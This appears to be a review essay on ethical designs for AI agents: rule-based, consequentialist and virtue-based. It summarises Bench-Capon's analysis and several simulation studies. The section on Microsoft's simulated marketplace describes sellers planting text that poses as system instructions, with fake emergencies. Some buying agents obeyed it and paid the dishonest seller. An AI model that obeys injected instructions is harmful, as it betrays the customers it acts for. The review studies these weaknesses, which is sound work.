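Monitoring helps before the first harmful surprise only if something odd happens beforehand and the agent can record it. The ant's diagram describes the world in five digits, none of which can represent a gun, so the ant could look straight at a gun without registering anything unusual. An agent needs observations richer than its model to notice that the model has left something out. After a failed prediction, the agent can at least stop relying on the model, if it survives. The chess program never gets a warning, because its predictions come true.

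The agent then needs a fallback. Maximin can't account for the gun if the agent's list of outcomes omits it. Stopping to ask a person is often sensible, but stopping also has consequences. In the scenario with the hole, the person dies if the robot stands still, even though the robot itself is safe.

### A market with dishonest sellers

Language-model agents have learned from far more material than any designer could put into a diagram. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how such agents shop when some sellers cheat. Microsoft built a simulated market in which some agents buy meals or building work for customers and others sell for businesses. The buying agents search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. Their instructions are to find the cheapest business that meets all the customer's requirements.

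The researchers compared an honest business description with five manipulative ones:

- false awards and certificates
- invented reviews and customer numbers
- scare stories about food poisoning at rival restaurants
- text posing as a system instruction to choose this business
- a stronger version with a fake emergency, which claimed that the authorities had closed or were investigating the competitors

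The tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although the fake emergency had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. False instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the dishonest seller. The two small models also paid more to sellers with invented awards or reviews.

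Every model also had a weakness that a seller could exploit without lying. Buying agents accepted the first offer between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever chose the third. This does no harm when the offers are equal, but in a real market it would reward sellers for answering quickly instead of charging less. Bansal and colleagues suspect that it also partly explains why agents did worse with more choice. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

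Some models resisted manipulation, but this is weak evidence that they can handle unforeseen situations. Fake reviews and rumours about competitors are old tactics, and false instructions were a well-known attack on language models by 2025, so the models' training data may have included all of them. The market was also static, in that sellers didn't revise tricks that had failed and buyers didn't learn from being cheated. The experiment therefore measured how agents handle a first encounter, not whether they recover from one. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are dated.

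A counterpart that searches for weaknesses is a harder test. Piche and colleagues' agent used the false claim that scissors beat rock against GPT-OSS-120B. Hardly any designer would think to list that claim in advance, and the model could presumably have stated the rule correctly if asked.

### Does broad training make fewer situations unforeseen?

In one sense, an agent built on a language model clearly can. The model was trained on text about armed robbery, payment fraud and team chess, so the agent can take them into account even if its designer never considered them. Bench-Capon's argument therefore doesn't go through in its original form. Many situations that would have been unforeseen are merely unlikely for such an agent, and it can reason about them as it would about any unlikely event.

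But an agent may know something and still not act on it. In Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk games, several models could identify the choice with the higher payoff but played the same way regardless. A shopping agent that can explain payment reversals in detail may still ship the goods. It makes little difference to the customer whether the agent's model left out the reversal or the agent ignored it.

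Broad training also makes the remaining gaps harder to find. Anyone can see in a few minutes that the ant's diagram contains no gun, but a large neural network can't be inspected this way, so designers have to look for its gaps by testing. They can only write tests for situations they have thought of. Tests with unseen teammates have the same limit, because someone still chooses the teammates. An automated attacker like Piche and colleagues' can try things the designer did not think of, but only within the game the designer gave it. Good results on familiar tricks may even make matters worse if they lead a business to remove the credit limit that would have capped the loss from an unfamiliar one.

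No amount of training would remove the chess program's difficulty. A language model has learned that a team sometimes needs a win at any risk, but it can't tell from its own board whether that is true of today's match.

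## Would an agent built on rules or virtues do better?

Bench-Capon considers two alternatives to the consequentialist agent. One follows fixed rules and draws on deontology, which judges an act by whether it conforms to moral rules. The other draws on virtue ethics, which judges an act by the character it expresses. Bench-Capon proposes this second kind for cases like the chess match, where it could take into account a teammate's argument that the team needs a win. In both designs, the designer does the moral thinking, and the agent only has to behave acceptably.

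### Deleting the forbidden moves

A rule-based agent can use the same diagram as the ant. The designer deletes the arrow for each forbidden action. If an action is compulsory, the designer deletes every arrow except the one for that action.

The designer deletes playing from the summer options because everyone dies if everyone plays. From the winter options, the designer deletes giving food to someone who played. The agent then works every summer and feasts every winter. It never has to estimate how likely its counterpart is to share, because neither remaining action depends on that. With the illustrative payoffs used earlier, it earns 2 a year.

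Two such agents earn 4 between them, when they could earn 5 by taking turns. The designer could add an exception for agents that have agreed to take turns, but then the diagram has to record agreements, and the designer has to foresee every worthwhile exception. The agent also can't break a rule in an emergency. Bench-Capon gives the example of a motorist who hits a pedestrian because swerving meant driving on the wrong side of the road.

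Removing the ant's ability to give food solves a problem that defeated the impartial ant, which could not keep its threat to refuse. The new ant can't relent in winter, so a selfish grasshopper that knows this has to grow its own food. But the ant also can't hand over food at gunpoint. If the grasshopper shoots it, the ant has done nothing wrong by deontological standards, and Bench-Capon calls it a martyr.

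### Weighing arguments

When Bench-Capon was writing in 2019, there were few if any virtue-based agents to describe, so the paper designs one. It uses *value-based argumentation*, which works roughly as follows:

1. The agent reads arguments off its diagram, each stating that an action leads to a certain state and so promotes or demotes a certain value.
2. It generates objections from a standard list of critical questions, such as whether the action has a bad side effect.
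3. It compares the values behind each argument and objection. An objection succeeds unless the argument it attacks rests on a value that the agent ranks higher.
4. It takes an action whose supporting argument survives.

The virtues depend on a ranking of needs by how basic they are. An agent is selfish if it puts its own less basic need above someone else's more basic one, and altruistic if it puts the other's more basic need first. Giving up its own more basic need for someone else's less basic one is a sacrifice, which is optional.

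The argument for playing in summer is that it brings pleasure. One objection is that playing is imprudent, because the agent may starve. If the agent replies that the worker will feed it, the second objection is that playing is selfish, because the worker would have to give up the feast so the agent can play. Both objections succeed, so the agent works. They fail if the two agents have agreed to take turns, because the food is then assured and the player will repay the debt. The agreement can be added as an extra argument without changing the diagram.

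In winter, altruism favours giving the grasshopper food. If the grasshopper is hungry because of an agreement, keeping promises also favours this. If it was idle, justice favours refusing, while tolerance favours overlooking a first offence. Bench-Capon allows different agents to rank justice and tolerance differently, so they are harder for a stranger to predict than agents with a fixed rule.

### Which design suits which system?

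Bench-Capon concludes that rules suit small closed systems, such as electronic institutions, where the designer can foresee every situation. Consequentialism suits larger problems that are still well defined, such as chess. Virtues suit problems that are too ill defined for the designer to foresee, where an agent needs other agents' arguments to find out what is going on.

The case for virtues is the weakest part of this verdict. The virtue-based agent predicts consequences from the same diagram, so it has the same gaps, and no virtue helps the ant notice the gun. The ant survives because the grasshopper tells it that it will die if it refuses. The ant adds this argument to its own, ranks its life above punishing the grasshopper, and hands over the food.

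A consequentialist ant could use the same message by adding "shot" to the possible outcomes of refusing. With the same payoffs as before, it should give whenever it estimates the chance of being shot at above 1 in 11. The chess program could accept a message that lowers the value of a draw from 0.5 to 0. The advantage comes from using messages from others, an ability Bench-Capon gives to only one of the three designs.

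Argumentation may still make an agent easier to check. If the chess program takes the draw because it ranks its own record above the team's success, anyone can see that preference in its ranking, but it might be hard to find in a complicated utility function. But Bench-Capon accepts that the design requires many more judgements about probability and risk, and that these may be unreliable.

### The price of listening

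An agent that accepts arguments from strangers also accepts bluffs and lies. Bench-Capon therefore has the agent decide what to believe before it decides what to do, by considering how trustworthy the source is, how likely the claim is and whether other evidence supports it. On this view, an ant that mistakes a true claim for a bluff is foolish but not unethical.

Suppose 1 per cent of grasshoppers have a gun, and all of them say so and shoot if the ant refuses them food. If 5 per cent of unarmed grasshoppers make the same claim, the probability that a claim is true is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17 per cent, and the ant should give. If half of them bluff, the probability is only 2 per cent and the ant should refuse. The ant should switch from refusing to giving when the probability reaches about 10 per cent. But if the ant gives food to anyone who claims to have a gun, every selfish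 grasshopper will make the claim and it will no longer be evidence of a gun, so the ant would do better to ask to see the gun.

Giving in to a real threat has a drawback too. Bench-Capon compares the armed grasshopper to the bandits in the film *The Magnificent Seven*, who take the villagers' harvest every year. An ant that always gives in survives the winter, but it gives the grasshopper a reason to come back.

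Messages about an agent's aims can be even more dangerous than messages about facts. An opponent could tell the chess program that the program's team needs a win, and the program would turn down a draw and probably lose. It should accept such a message only from its own team, so it must be able to identify the sender. Some shopping agents in Microsoft's simulated market failed to do this and obeyed sellers' text disguised as system instructions.

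### When does following a rule beat calculating?

The philosopher R. M. Hare offered a way to combine rules with consequentialism. In a 1963 passage that Bench-Capon quotes, he describes people working out a moral question from first principles and then "crystallizing" the answer into a general principle, so that they need less thought next time. Such rules are heuristics. In unfamiliar or critical situations, an agent should go back to first principles if it has time.

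An agent with a poor model of its counterpart can do worse by calculating than by following a rule, even though this advice seems to favour calculating when a stranger makes the situation unfamiliar. Suppose a selfish agent must choose between playing and working in summer. Half of its possible counterparts would feed it with probability 0.95, and half with probability 0.5. As in the earlier example, playing is worth 3.75 with the first kind and −7.5 with the second, while working is always worth 2. If the agent plays whenever it judges its counterpart to be generous, it gains 1.75 over working when that judgement is right and loses 9.5 when it is wrong. If it judges both kinds equally well, it has to be right more than 84 per cent of the time to beat the rule "always work".

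An agent that knew its judgement was right only 75 per cent of the time would work every summer. So in this example, calculating does worse than the rule only if the agent overrates its judgement. That is a real danger with strangers, because the agent has had little chance to check its judgement against experience.

A rule also protects an agent from a counterpart that tries to manipulate its calculations. Bench-Capon notes that Hare later worried about people "cooking" their moral reasoning to suit themselves, especially under stress, and replies that software should not be vulnerable to stress. But a counterpart can still distort an agent's reasoning by supplying false arguments. An agent that ignores arguments is immune to this, although a counterpart that learns the rule can look for situations the rule handles badly.

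### A rescue vehicle

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, compared five designs in 1,000 simulated rescues. Each took place on a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and several hazard zones. The user assigned the agent one victim to save. The agent had 45 time units to reach each victim, and could carry two at once. In the version summarised here, hazard zones were forbidden to the rule-following designs but did not slow the vehicle down:

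| Design | Makes detours for other victims | Avoids hazards | Assigned victim saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | 63.3% |
| Rule-following | No | Yes | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian with rules | Yes | Yes | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Only if it can still save the assigned victim | Yes | 81.1% |

In another version, each move into a hazard cell took six time units instead of one. The amoral agent's success rate dropped to 72.6 per cent, below the rule-following agent's 81.3 per cent. The rule against entering hazards therefore raised the success rate when hazards caused delay and lowered it when they didn't, as one would expect of a heuristic.

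In the version without delays, the dutiful agent saved an average of 1.54 victims per mission, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian agent with rules. This does not show that duty is better than utility, because the utilitarian designs were short-sighted. They took a detour if it would raise their score immediately after they picked up the extra victim. Picking someone up added 50 points and each unit of time subtracted 1, so a five-move detour raised the immediate score even if it meant that the assigned victim would die later. The dutiful agent avoided this by checking a further consequence. A utilitarian agent that planned to the end of the mission could have made the same check, but Muñoz-Avila and colleagues did not test one.

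There were no unknown counterparts in these rescues. The vehicle was the only agent making choices, and the victims simply waited.

### Stealing insulin

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) tested a planner that weighs several moral theories by argument. In the test scenario, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will get more in 200 minutes. He has a 60 per cent chance of dying in every ten minutes without it, so waiting is almost certainly fatal. He can try to steal some from his neighbour Carla, with a 20 per cent chance of being caught on the way. If he succeeds, Carla has a 10 per cent chance of dying in each ten-minute period.

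The planner evaluates each plan in hindsight from every possible outcome. It counts one objection for each moral theory by which another plan would have led to a better outcome and was also the better choice in advance. It then weights each outcome's count by its probability and chooses the plan with the lowest total.

When Hal's and Carla's welfare ranked equally, the planner chose to steal, with a score of 0.109. Adding an absolute ban on stealing, ranked equally with their welfare, raised the score to 0.237 but did not change the choice. A rule that allowed stealing if Hal left compensation gave a score of 0.147, but that test also ranked Carla's welfare below Hal's. When Carla's welfare came first, Hal had to stay at home, so the outcome depended on how the designer ranked their welfare.

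Carla is not an unknown counterpart either, because she never responds to Hal and the planner knows all the probabilities. Kolker and colleagues mention a 2023 planner by Grandi and colleagues that handles uncertainty about other agents without probabilities, by planning optimistically, pessimistically or to avoid blame. Kolker and colleagues' own method gets much slower as problems grow, and they recommend it for small ones.

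### Moral agents and selfish counterparts

More relevant evidence comes from Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They paired agents that learned by trial and error over 10,000 rounds, without being told what kind of counterpart they faced. The counterpart's disposition was therefore unknown, but its capability was not, since it could only cooperate or defect. Each agent learned from a different reward:

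- a selfish agent from its own payoff
- a utilitarian agent from the sum of both payoffs
- a rule-following agent from a penalty for defecting against a counterpart that had just cooperated
- a kind agent from a bonus for cooperating
- an equality-minded agent from how equal the payoffs were

In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. The utilitarian, rule-following and kind agents kept cooperating with it, and it exploited them in every run. Cooperating still served the utilitarian agent's goal, because being exploited produced a combined payoff of 5 and mutual defection only 4. The rule-following agent was allowed to defect against a defector but got no reward for doing so. Only the equality-minded agent defected in return. It also exploited the cooperative agents in 15 to 20 per cent of runs, though with longer training it slowly learned to cooperate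 with them.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, let agents choose their partners in populations of 16, half of which were of one type. Rule-following agents learned to pick partners that defected, because their rule did not restrict the choice of partner and no move against a defector could break it. The defectors then exploited them, and the rule-followers had the lowest game payoffs of the nine types tested. About 60 per cent of moves were cooperative when rule-followers were in the majority, compared with about 70 per cent when utilitarian or kind agents were.

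### Rules that agents agree among themselves

Designers might avoid some of these gaps by letting agents work out rules together. Nallur and Collier (2019), in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, argue that no designer can foresee every interaction between agents from different makers. They propose a tournament in which agents play many different games. Each agent can simulate the consequences of its actions, recognise others across games, and propose rules that others accept or reject. Agents keep the rules that benefit them, and the rules that most agents still follow at the end become the group's ethics.

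Nallur and Collier reported no results. Their design also assumes that agents keep to the rules they have accepted and can recognise one another, neither of which holds for a fraudster who changes names. Nallur and Collier acknowledge that the agents may settle on rules that people find unacceptable, and suggest excluding some kinds of rule from the start. They accept that a designer's rules may be good enough where ethicists agree on the right behaviour and the patterns of interaction are well known.

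Stenseke (2022) later developed parts of this idea in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, building agents that learn virtues from experience. The agents live on an island and cross dangerous bridges to find food. They can beg from one another, call for rescue and lie about where the food is. Each agent has levels of courage, generosity and honesty, which it adjusts according to whether its actions bring it closer to its goal. The agents learned to handle these cooperation problems, but the designer still chose both the virtues and the goal.

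Negotiation over ethics has advanced less. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) finds that automated negotiators mostly bargain over price, and that methods for bringing ethical values into agreements between systems are still needed. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) describes an earlier system in which robots negotiated over whose ethical preferences should come first, for example when two users needed the same lift. That system could not handle more than two users at a time.
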